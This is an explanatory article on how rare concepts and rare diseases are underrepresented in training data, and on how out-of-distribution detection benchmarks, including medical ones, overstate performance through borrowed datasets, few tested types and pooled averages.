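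It's also uncertain how much of the trend comes from rarity itself, because the concepts' frequencies weren't assigned at random and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. The study's own test of rare concepts, *Let It Wag!*, has 290 categories, including the black rosy finch and particular variants of airliners. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for the more capable models. Part of that gap is probably due to difficulty, since telling one finch from another would be hard even with plentiful examples.

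### Why CLIP copes with imbalance better than ordinary classifiers

The log-linear trend shows that CLIP is weaker on rare concepts, but an ordinary classifier trained on equally lopsided data would do even worse on them. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* They trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same images, with the same type of image network, and found that each category's accuracy followed its frequency less closely in CLIP.

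The training task explains much of the difference. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 categories for every image, so it can reduce its errors by favouring the common ones. CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch. In one of the study's datasets, a batch of 1,024 images covered about 600 categories, so when the correct answer is a rare category, many of the common ones are absent and CLIP cannot choose them instead. Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the ordinary classifier a random subset of the categories at each step. Its bias towards common categories fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions such as "a photo of a dog".

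More descriptive captions, more data and more varied images within each category reduced the bias further. Captions about things outside the 1,000 test categories also helped, which is direct evidence that one kind of breadth matters. An ordinary classifier cannot use images of those things unless someone labels them.

Models sometimes do surprisingly well on rare categories. In YFCC-15M, 29 of ImageNet's categories appear fewer than ten times, yet a CLIP model trained on that collection recognised at least half of the test images in 12 of them. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" each appeared once, but the model scored 72% on the first and 6% on the second. A likely reason is that few things look like a potter's wheel, while many dogs look like a curly-coated retriever. Wen and colleagues similarly found that when CLIP models trained on 400 million images or more fail on a category,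 they mostly confuse it with a few similar ones. A model would probably do worse on a rare disease that resembles a common one than on a rare disease that looks distinctive.

On average, though, the models still did worse on rare categories. The bias was stronger for bird species, flowers and satellite images, which are either hard to tell apart or uncommon on the web. In an extreme test, the researchers trained CLIP from scratch on about 450,000 images, with some categories cut to a single image or none, and it failed on those categories. Its performance recovered when it used the text encoder of an existing CLIP model, but that encoder had learned about the missing categories from its own, much larger training set.

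### Rare facts in language models

Language models have a similar weakness with facts. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a method for answering questions on obscure subjects, cites a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that even very large models struggled to memorise facts that rarely appeared in their training text. The paper calls a question long-tail if the person or thing it asks about occurs less often than some threshold.

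*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the explanations researchers have since proposed. One concerns pre-training, in which the model adjusts its weights to predict the next word better. A fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears, so a rare fact produces a few erratic adjustments that later text can overwrite. The training objective also rewards plausible guesses. In the survey's example, a model may predict that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, which is likely in general but wrong about a particular notable person.

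Other losses happen after pre-training. Further training can teach a model to avoid obscure questions, and common methods of generating text discard unlikely words, which may include the correct rare name. The survey does not establish how much each cause contributes, but together these causes suggest that a model may fail on a rare fact even if its training text contained it.

Newer measurements mostly agree that models are still less accurate on rare facts. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote biographies in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), its claims about rarely mentioned people were correct substantially less often than its claims about well-known ones. Size alone brought limited gains in *PretrainRL* (2026), where accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 13.05% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 19.41% for one with 14 billion. Additional training designed to improve factual recall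 raised the larger model's accuracy to 63.44%, so its earlier low score was not because it was too small to store the facts.

Here too, frequency only partly explains which facts a model learns and retains. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot over intervals of 20,000 training steps. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. All these results concern what a model can recall unaided, and a system that can search for the answer depends less on its memory.

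CLIP's relative robustness to imbalanced data may not carry over to the models that hospitals might use to diagnose scans, because those models generate text, as language models do. Wen and colleagues suggest that such models may be inherently more vulnerable to imbalanced data, but they did not test this.

### What a broader collection adds

The log-linear relation can be used to estimate how more web data would affect accuracy on rare types. If a collection doubles in size and the count of every concept doubles with it, accuracy rises by b · log₁₀(2), or about 1.9 points if b is 6.2. A concept with five images gains as much as one with 5,000, so the gap in accuracy between them doesn't change. This assumes a perfectly straight line and the same model, and larger models may narrow the gap somewhat.

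Web collections seem to share the same rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept counts in four collections that differed greatly in size and in how they were gathered and filtered, and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. In all four, more than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collection. Adding one web collection to another will therefore mostly add images of things that were already common. Some concepts with a few images will gain hundreds and become familiar, but models will still be weak on the types that remain rare.

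Collecting examples of a particular rare type is much more efficient than enlarging the whole collection. In the table above, the ViT-B-16 network trained on LAION-400M scores about 9 points higher on concepts with 100 to 1,000 images than on those with one to ten. If the extra images cause that difference, a few hundred well-chosen scans could improve performance on one rare disease more than doubling the whole collection would, but the developer would first have to know which disease was missing.

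## How a test of the unknown becomes a test of known types

Outlier detection is the remaining safeguard for diseases that nobody thought to collect examples of, but it is hard to test. The test inputs must be unfamiliar to the model, yet researchers can use only inputs that somebody has already collected and labelled.

### Building an outlier benchmark

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods, building their tests according to common practice. They start with a reference dataset, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), and count its categories as known. They then take outliers from public datasets with other categories. For CIFAR-10 these are CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other categories), Tiny ImageNet, and collections of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They remove outlier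 images that overlap with the known categories, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

Next, the researchers train a classifier on the reference images. A detector flags a test image x if its strangeness score S(x) reaches a threshold λ. The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence, so an image counts as strange if no category gets a high probability. Other methods use the network's internal features, such as how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The researchers calculate the AUROC for separating the reference images from each borrowed dataset, then average the results.

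Benchmarks usually separate near-outliers, which resemble the reference categories, from far-outliers, which don't. For CIFAR-10, the apples and bottles in CIFAR-100 are near-outliers, while images of house numbers are far-outliers. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by meaning. They instead called a dataset near if existing detectors did badly on it. Neither definition depends on how rare the outliers are in the world.

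### What borrowed datasets contain

A borrowed dataset contains only the types its makers needed for another purpose. The house-number collection, for example, contains only digits. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) note in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that several earlier methods could distinguish CIFAR-100's categories from house numbers with an AUROC close to 99%. Testing only on house numbers would have made the problem look nearly solved, but the best earlier score was about 85% when CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers.

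Borrowed images can also differ from the reference images in ways unrelated to category. Zhang and colleagues excluded two outlier sets used in earlier work because resizing had left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. They also ran a version of the ImageNet test in which the normal images included blurred photographs, artworks and other unusual pictures of known categories. The AUROC of most methods on near-outliers fell by more than 10 points, so many detectors were apparently responding to unusual appearance as well as to unknown categories.

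Some images borrowed as outliers contain objects from the known categories. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the images from Places contained an object from an ImageNet category, as did 57.0% from Species and 53.4% from SSB-easy. The two cleanest sets had 4.9% and 2.5%. Sometimes the categories overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the object is incidental to the label, as when a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate or a picture labelled "striped" shows a zebra.

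This error makes detectors look worse than they are, and it penalises the better ones most. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong model recognised the oranges in the background, treated the image as familiar and lost a mark for it. A weaker model recognised nothing and got the credit. If a share q of the outliers contains reference objects, and a perfect detector scores those images like normal ones, its AUROC is

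(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

In SSB-hard, one of the two near-outlier sets that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet, q was 41.6%, so a perfect detector would reach only about 79%. If the copy they used has a similar share of reference objects, the average for the two sets cannot go much above 90%. Low scores on near-outliers are therefore weaker evidence of failure than they seem.

### Checking every image

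The other near-outlier set is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three researchers checked every image themselves and removed any that were ambiguous or showed even part of a reference object. They chose the classes for variety and difficulty, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a model might be given.

NINCO's classes show which outliers a detector misses. For each class, Bitterwolf and colleagues report the false positive rate at 95% recall, which here is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal. The detector with the best average over the 64 classes used a vision transformer (ViT), a type of image network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. It still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which are hard for most people to identify and which it often took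 for sea lions. It also accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, 73% of the chicken quesadillas and 84% of the donuts, though most people can easily identify a donut.

A second pre-trained network, ConvNeXt, also had a good average. It rarely did better on the classes where the ViT failed, and it missed some that the ViT detected, such as the long-tailed silverfish. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for each class, so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them.

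They added 17 simple tests with artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones like those a broken or covered camera might produce. Methods that did well on natural outliers often failed these tests. One such method, ViM, accepted every white image when used with the pre-trained ViT. Pre-trained models generally failed fewer of these tests, but ViM and two other feature-based methods each failed several on at least 21 of the 26 models.

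### Tuning on the test's own types

Most detectors have adjustable settings, such as how many neighbouring training images to compare an input with. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers used the test outliers to choose these settings for several well-known methods. This gives optimistic scores, since a setting that suits textures and house numbers may not suit other types of outlier.

Some methods also train on outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outlier categories for training overlapped with those for testing, which, according to the paper on its successor, "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". The successor uses separate outlier categories for training, tuning and testing, but its tuning images for ImageNet still come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies some of the test outliers. Tuning may therefore fit the detector to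 the style of those test images, even if it doesn't include their categories.

Putting training and test outliers in separate categories does not remove the advantage if they look alike. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on outliers from 597 other ImageNet categories, which look much like one of the near-outlier test sets. Its AUROC on near-outliers was 88.30%, compared with 80.27% for a plain classifier's confidence score. On far-outliers, which look quite different, the gain was less than half as large, from 77.76% to 81.41%. Several methods that used no outliers for training did better on these far-outliers.

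A field can also adapt to its tests over time, even if every researcher tunes correctly. On ImageNet's far-outliers, the confidence score, which dates from 2017, reaches an AUROC of 85.23%, while ASH, a method from 2023, reaches 95.74%. On near-outliers the gain is about 2 points, from 76.02% to 78.17%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-outliers may have been slower partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-outliers. But near-outliers are also harder, and the reference objects in SSB-hard limit how much any method can gain.

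ASH beats the simple confidence score on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10's far-outliers it scored 78.49%, well below the simple score's 90.73%. The two tests used different networks as well as different data, so overfitting to ImageNet's outliers isn't the only possible cause. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the test set-ups of more than 100 papers and found that the choice of datasets varied greatly, so the field has not been tuning to one fixed list. Still, ASH's results show that a method's lead on one group of outliers is a poor basis for expecting it to lead on another.

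### Giving the model the outliers' names

Fort and colleagues found that CLIP can detect outliers much better if it is told what they are called. They used CLIP zero-shot and gave it two lists of names, one for the reference categories and one for the outlier categories. CLIP computes a similarity zᵢ between an image x and each name i. The detector turns the similarities into probabilities and adds up those of the reference names:

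p(in | x) = Σ exp(zᵢ) over the reference names ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ) over all the names

A low p(in | x) means the image is probably an outlier. Suppose the reference names are "sunflower" and "turtle", the outlier name is "automobile", and a photograph of a car has similarities of 2, 1 and 4 to these names. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 54.6, so p(in | x) is 10.1/64.7, or about 16%, and the detector flags the car. Without the outlier name, the probabilities of the two reference names would add up to 100% for every image, so the detector would have to rely on something else, such as CLIP's confidence in its best match, which here is 73% for "sunflower".

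The names made a large difference to the AUROC:

| Reference set | Outliers | Reference names only | With outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90% | 99.95% |

For the house numbers, the only name that Fort and colleagues added was the word "number".

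With both lists, the detector is sorting images into known categories, so the test is closed-set. In the first two rows of the table, swapping the reference and outlier datasets changes the score by about 20 points when the detector lacks the outlier names, but both scores are 94.68% when it has them. The scores must then match because the model chooses among the same 110 names whichever dataset is the reference, and the probability for one list is 100% minus the probability for the other.

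If an image shows something on neither list, such as a violin, CLIP still has to divide 100% of the probability among the names it has. Whether the detector flags the violin then depends on which of the named categories it resembles. The test can't reveal this weakness because every outlier in it belongs to a named category.

Fort and colleagues openly call the names a weak form of exposure to outliers, and they have in mind applications where developers know the names but have no images. A hospital could reasonably use the method by listing every rare brain disease in a textbook. But it would work only for diseases whose appearance the model had learned to connect with their names, and accuracy tends to be low on concepts that are scarce in pre-training. The test score would not show how well the model detects a disease missing from the list.

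Example images help in much the same way. Fort and colleagues took a ViT-based network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. Before seeing any outlier examples, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 96.23%. One example of each of the ten outlier classes raised this to 98.70%, and ten of each raised it to 99.46%. A test on an eleventh class would be needed to find out whether any of that gain extends beyond those ten.

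A later method, in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), has a language model supply the outlier names. This is closer to a real application, where nobody has the test's list of outliers. However, the names it gives for ImageNet are mostly familiar scenery, such as "Waterfall", "Sunset" and "Milky Way". They also include "Underwater coral reef", although coral reef is one of ImageNet's own categories. If this list is typical, asking a language model to name outliers produces common things rather than rare ones.

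### Outliers from the pre-training data

Researchers may give a detector no names or examples of the outliers and still use a model that learned about them in pre-training. Fort and colleagues reached 96.23% without outlier examples, well above the previous best of about 85%. But ImageNet-21K includes the ordinary ImageNet categories, among them many breeds of dog, and "dog" is one of the ten outlier classes in CIFAR-10. The network had therefore learned to recognise dogs from labelled examples before it was tested on them as outliers.

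One of their comparisons gives an idea of how much the labels may matter. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K without labels reached 88.78%, while one pre-trained with labels reached 93.05%. The second was fine-tuned for fewer steps so that the two had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. Training with labels for the outlier categories could explain the difference of about 4 points, but labels may also improve a network's features in general. Both networks were pre-trained on the same images, so the comparison cannot show how either would perform on types absent from pre-training.

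Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K categories with those that don't. Any special benefit from having seen a class should appear only in the first group, but they found no substantial difference. Their results for the Galápagos fur seal suggest why. A classifier with all the ImageNet-21K categories labelled 92% of the images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Yet the best detector, whose network had the same kind of pre-training, accepted 98% of these images as normal. Evidently, a detector doesn't always benefit from what its network learned in pre-training once developers have fine-tuned the network on a smaller set of categories. Overlap with the pre-training data makes a test less open, but it seems to inflate scores less reliably than giving the detector the names of the outlier classes does.

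The kind of pre-training also matters. On NINCO, ImageNet-21K pre-training helped most networks, but CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were poor detectors despite their high accuracy, and zero-shot CLIP was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On the ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier of the same design on far outliers, with mixed results on near ones. DINOv2, a model pre-trained on images without labels, was better than the ordinary classifier on both. These results are evidence that large-scale pre-training can help a model flag outliers. It is harder to tell how much it would help with types missing from the pre-training data, because CLIP's data, at least, probably covered many of the outlier categories.

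### Medical benchmarks

Medical imaging has fewer public datasets to draw on. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) object that most tests in an earlier medical benchmark used a single outlier dataset or had no near-outliers. They built three benchmarks from 14 datasets and used them to compare 24 methods that work with an already trained classifier.

In the first benchmark, the classifier sorts microscope images of tumour cells, and the near-outliers are cells from six other cancer types, some from dogs. In the second, it recognises surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder removal, and the near-outliers come from videos with other instruments or of other operations. In the third, it separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. The near-outliers are 595 scans of patients with strokes, 1,251 scans of patients with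 gliomas (a kind of brain tumour), and CT scans of the same people as in the reference set. The CT scans are a different kind of image but show no new disease. The brain benchmark therefore uses only two diseases to test the detection of unfamiliar disease, and both were common targets of earlier research.

Gutbrod and colleagues also tune the methods on held-out parts of the near-outlier datasets. For strokes and gliomas, they use 10% of the scans for tuning and 90% for testing. The tuning and test scans therefore show the same diseases, whereas Zhang and colleagues use different categories for tuning and testing. A hospital using such a detector would have no examples of the unknown disease to tune it on.

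The ranking of methods differs greatly from the one on photographs. The table gives the AUROC on near-outliers for seven methods, with the ImageNet figures from Zhang and colleagues:

| Method | Main source of its score | ImageNet | Average of three medical benchmarks | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | Both | 78.17% | 57.57% | 76.52% |
| ReAct | Both | 77.38% | 58.67% | 70.23% |
| Classifier's confidence | Category probabilities | 76.02% | 53.19% | 53.50% |
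| ViM | Both | 72.08% | 80.74% | 98.40% |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 71.10% | 71.58% | 97.66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features of one layer | 55.44% | 78.61% | 96.15% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | Features of many layers | 49.67% | 96.14% | 99.46% |

The Mahalanobis methods measure how far an image's features lie from the centre of each known category, adjusting for how spread out the features are. The version that combines many layers ranked first of 24 methods on the medical benchmarks but performed at chance on ImageNet. ASH, the best of the seven methods on ImageNet, ranked twelfth on the medical benchmarks.

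Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs, so the features of normal cases cluster more tightly and unusual ones stand out more. Confidence, however, can be badly misleading. When the instrument classifier identified a grasper in the reference videos, it gave an average probability of 79.07%. For its "grasper" predictions in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, where the instruments were new to it, the average was 94.04%.

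Gutbrod and colleagues caution that the ensemble seems to detect differences between scanners and laboratories more than differences in disease. In the tumour benchmark, it scored close to 99% or higher on outliers that differed from the reference set in both cancer type and scanner. It scored 71.50% and 73.78% on two groups of outliers from the same institute and scanner model as the reference images, where only the tumour was new.

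The same explanation could account for the near-perfect scores on the brain benchmark, since the stroke and glioma scans come from different collections than the reference scans. The ensemble also scored 100%, and ViM 98.82%, on scans that showed no new disease but were taken with a different scanner or MRI setting. A detector that flags every scan from elsewhere would do extremely well on this benchmark but could still miss a rare disease in scans from a hospital's own machine.

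Other well-known medical collections have more types, but not many more. The counts in the NOVA slides by Bercea and colleagues range from one disease in BraTS, the source of the glioma scans, to 30 in fastMRI+, with the chest X-ray collections ChestX-ray14 and PadChest in between. The BraTS count agrees with the description by Gutbrod and colleagues, but the others are approximate and depend on what counts as a type. A label may name a finding that several diseases can cause, such as calcification, so the number of labels isn't the number of diseases. Researchers testing outlier detection also need some of a collection's classes as the reference, which leaves fewer to serve as outliers. Even counted generously, these collections cover very few rare brain diseases, or none.

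### Keeping the types unknown

Some tests are designed to keep developers from preparing for particular outliers, for example by dividing the categories by date of discovery. One test with bacterial DNA, which Fort and colleagues also used, takes ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as the reference. It uses 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning and another 60 discovered later for the final test. This imitates the real problem well, because a program in use will encounter bacteria that nobody had described when its developers trained it.

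Fort and colleagues pre-trained a network on DNA sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten known classes. It reached an AUROC of 77.49% on the newest bacteria, compared with 64.75% for an earlier network without pre-training. Pre-training clearly helped, but the score is far below those on CIFAR. When they trained on examples of the newest classes, which the test does not allow, the AUROC rose as high as 88.48%. The network tended to do better on outlier classes that were genetically more distant from the known ones.

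Diseases rarely have such a convenient timeline, so the organisers of the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) instead hide the test anomalies from participants. Gutbrod and colleagues describe the reference data as MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of people over 50 referred for colonoscopy. The test includes medical conditions absent from the reference data and scans that the organisers artificially corrupted or altered.

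Hidden anomalies make it much harder to tune a method to the test, and with artificial ones the organisers can add types for which no collection of patients exists. But an artificial change may be easier or harder to spot than a real disease, so a good score on artificial changes doesn't establish that a detector would catch the disease. In MOOD, no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use, and performance varied substantially with the type of anomaly, so a method's overall score depended on which anomalies the organisers chose and how many of each they included.

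## How few types and pooled averages distort the score

A score like those in MOOD depends partly on which outlier types happen to be tested. It can also reflect a preference for common types, or the number of images of each type in the average. Testing more types reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a preference for common types or stop an average from hiding the results on rare ones.

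### Too few types

Suppose researchers draw K outlier types at random from a very large pool, test n images of each, and average the results. The model's true performance differs between types with variance T, and results for images of the same type differ with an average variance W. The variance of the average score is

Var(mean) = T/K + W/(nK)

Adding images shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks only if the researchers add types.

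As an illustration, take a detector that catches 70% of outliers on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between types, so T is 0.2² = 0.04. Each image is either caught or missed, so the total variance for a random image is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. That leaves 0.17 for W. With 900 images, the standard error depends heavily on how many types they cover:

| Types | Images per type | T/K | W/(nK) | Standard error |
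|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 0.0133 | 0.0002 | 11.6 points |
| 30 | 30 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 3.9 points |
| 300 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1.8 points |

The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(0.7 × 0.3/900), gives 1.5 points in all three cases because it treats the images as unrelated. That figure is nearly right for 300 types but far too small for three. With three types, even a million images would leave a standard error of 11.5 points, and 900 images estimate the average about as precisely as 16 images that each show a different, randomly chosen type.

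Some research fields routinely test on a single source of shifted data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) reports this practice for methods meant to keep working on data from new sources, and recommends testing on several sources instead. If each source counts as a type, a test on one source has a standard error of about 20 points in the example above. Researchers also can't estimate T from one source, so they can't tell from the result how uncertain it is.

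Sampling error can make a score too low as easily as too high, but when people pick the method with the highest score, that score tends to be too high. If five equally good methods had independent errors of 11.6 points, the best score would on average be about 13 points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because a type that is hard for one method is often hard for the others too.

A related calculation applies when the detector passes on every type in the test, where passing might mean catching at least 80% of the cases. If a share f of all types would fail, the probability that K random types all pass is (1 − f)ᴷ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

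f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

With five types, the 95% confidence bound f is 45%, so up to that share of all types could still fail. With 281 types, the number of diseases in NOVA, the bound falls to about 1%. With two types, the strokes and gliomas in the brain benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, it is 78%.

The number of images doesn't appear in this formula, but researchers need enough images of each type to tell whether it passes. Three are too few, because a detector that catches only 37% of a disease's cases has a 5% chance of catching all three. A test with many types and few images of each can therefore measure the average well but can't reliably show whether any one disease passes.

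### Choosing common types

These formulas assume that researchers draw the types at random. In practice, they use types that already have large image collections, and those are mostly common ones. The expected score is then the average over such types, which may be far from the average over all types.

Suppose there are 1,000 diseases, and a detector catches 85% of cases for each of the 20 common ones and 60% for each of the 980 rare ones. Its average over all diseases is 60.5%. A test that covers only the 20 common diseases will give a score close to 85%, and adding more images will only bring it closer to 85%. The bound will also be wrong. If a disease passes when the detector catches at least 80% of its cases, every tested disease passes, and the formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of all diseases that fail, when the true share is 98%.

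CLIP tends to be more accurate on concepts that occur more often in its training data, which is a reason to expect common types to be easier, but some common diseases are hard to spot and some rare ones are easy to spot.

NOVA's cases are not a random sample either, because they come from a teaching archive, to which doctors presumably submit scans they find instructive. The 1% bound would therefore not strictly hold for a model that passed on all 281 diseases, but the test would still be far more informative than one on two or three diseases.

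### Pooling common and rare cases

A test may include rare types and still hide them in its average. Suppose a model is right on 90% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, and common cases make up 95% of the test. Its pooled score is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

If the model got every rare case wrong, it would still score 85.5%. Another model with 92% accuracy on common cases and only 10% on rare ones would score 87.9% and rank higher.

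The model's expected accuracy for a randomly chosen patient is 87.5% if rare cases also make up 5% of the hospital's patients. In a specialist hospital where they make up 20%, the same model would be right 80% of the time. For a patient with one of the rare diseases, its expected accuracy is 40% in either hospital.

### Hidden stratification

Common and rare cases can be separated only if someone has labelled them, and often nobody has. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of tumour, and a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and find performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

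Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in the ChestX-ray14 dataset. A radiologist reviewed an existing model's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUROC was 87% overall, 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for cases without one.

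About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so patients already under treatment dominated the overall score. The model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless. Weighting 94% and 77% by their shares gives about 91%, which doesn't match the overall figure, presumably because the three calculations used different comparison scans. The gap between the two groups is large either way.

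The same paper reports an AUROC of 99.4% for a hip fracture detector. The detector caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about 30% of the misses.

Rarity was only one of the causes. The detector caught 95.7% of the 29 fractures in the rarest location, which was not significantly worse than its overall result. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and metal hardware 11%, but a model's AUROC was only 76% on the disease and 98% on the hardware, against 91% overall. Degenerative disease is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters much clinically, but it shows that a common type can also be hard to detect.

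*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of mammograms, also found that models were more likely to miss one type of abnormality, architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This held even after the analysis adjusted for age, race and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed findings.

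Hospitals can split a score by age, sex or scanner if they recorded these, but the important split may be one that nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) both make this point, so the problem was still unsolved in 2026.

Automatic searches help only sometimes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images by the model's internal features and compared groups with high and low error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person looking at the groups could have spotted the problem. In MURA, the groups hardly differed in hardware or degenerative disease. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* suggests that such searches can fail because training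 tends to make a network insensitive to differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a scanner renders an image. The network's features may therefore not separate the images that those differences affect.

### When the better model does worse

Pooling can also hide that a model that does better on the reference data does worse on some of the new cases. Effective robustness is based on a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better on the reference data also do better on shifted data. If this pattern held everywhere, a hospital could choose the model that does best on familiar data and expect it to do best on unfamiliar data too.

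Many researchers have also taken the pattern as evidence that shortcuts rarely do much harm. A model that relies on chest drains gains accuracy where most patients already have one and loses it where patients are untreated. If this trade-off were common, we would expect some plots to slope downwards.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for downward slopes inside tests whose overall slope is upward. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same reference data. It records which shifted images each model classifies correctly, then searches for a subset S of a fixed size that minimises

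corr(a, a_S)

Here a is the list of the models' reference accuracies and a_S is the list of their accuracies on the subset. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen subset size. The method also rescales the accuracies, much as Taori and colleagues do.

Models with higher reference accuracy can do better on shifted data overall but worse on a subset of it. In a small example, models A, B and C have reference accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. On six of ten shifted images, they get two, four and six right. On the other four, they get three, two and one right. Their accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 60% to 70% across all ten images, but falls from 75% to 50% to 25% on the subset of four.

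Salaudeen and colleagues applied this to real datasets, looking for the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. In the chest X-ray task, models classify whether a scan has any abnormal finding. Four collections serve as the reference data, and a fifth, from a single institution, is the shifted data. In Camelyon, models detect tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. The correlations in the table come from models that were not used to choose the subset, and the rank correlation depends only on the order of the models.

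| Shifted data | Total cases | Largest subset | Share | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
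| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The subset makes up more than half of the shifted data only for chest X-rays. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models may explain the negative figures.

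A negative correlation is a tendency across models, so the best model doesn't necessarily become the worst. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets, where the tendency is often weak, so the statement fits smaller subsets better. On 30,000 of the chest X-rays, or 42%, the correlation is −0.99, so choosing a model by its reference accuracy would be close to the worst strategy for those patients.

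### Can one always find a bad subset?

One could object that searching thousands of images for ones that go against the trend is bound to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks relevant to this objection.

They divided the models into three groups, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to select the best settings and 20% to calculate the final correlation. If the subset only reflected accidents in how particular models turned out, the negative correlation should have disappeared in the last group. They also put different families of network in different groups, for example choosing the subset with one family and testing it on another. The correlation became weaker but didn't disappear, which suggests that part of it is specific to the type of network.

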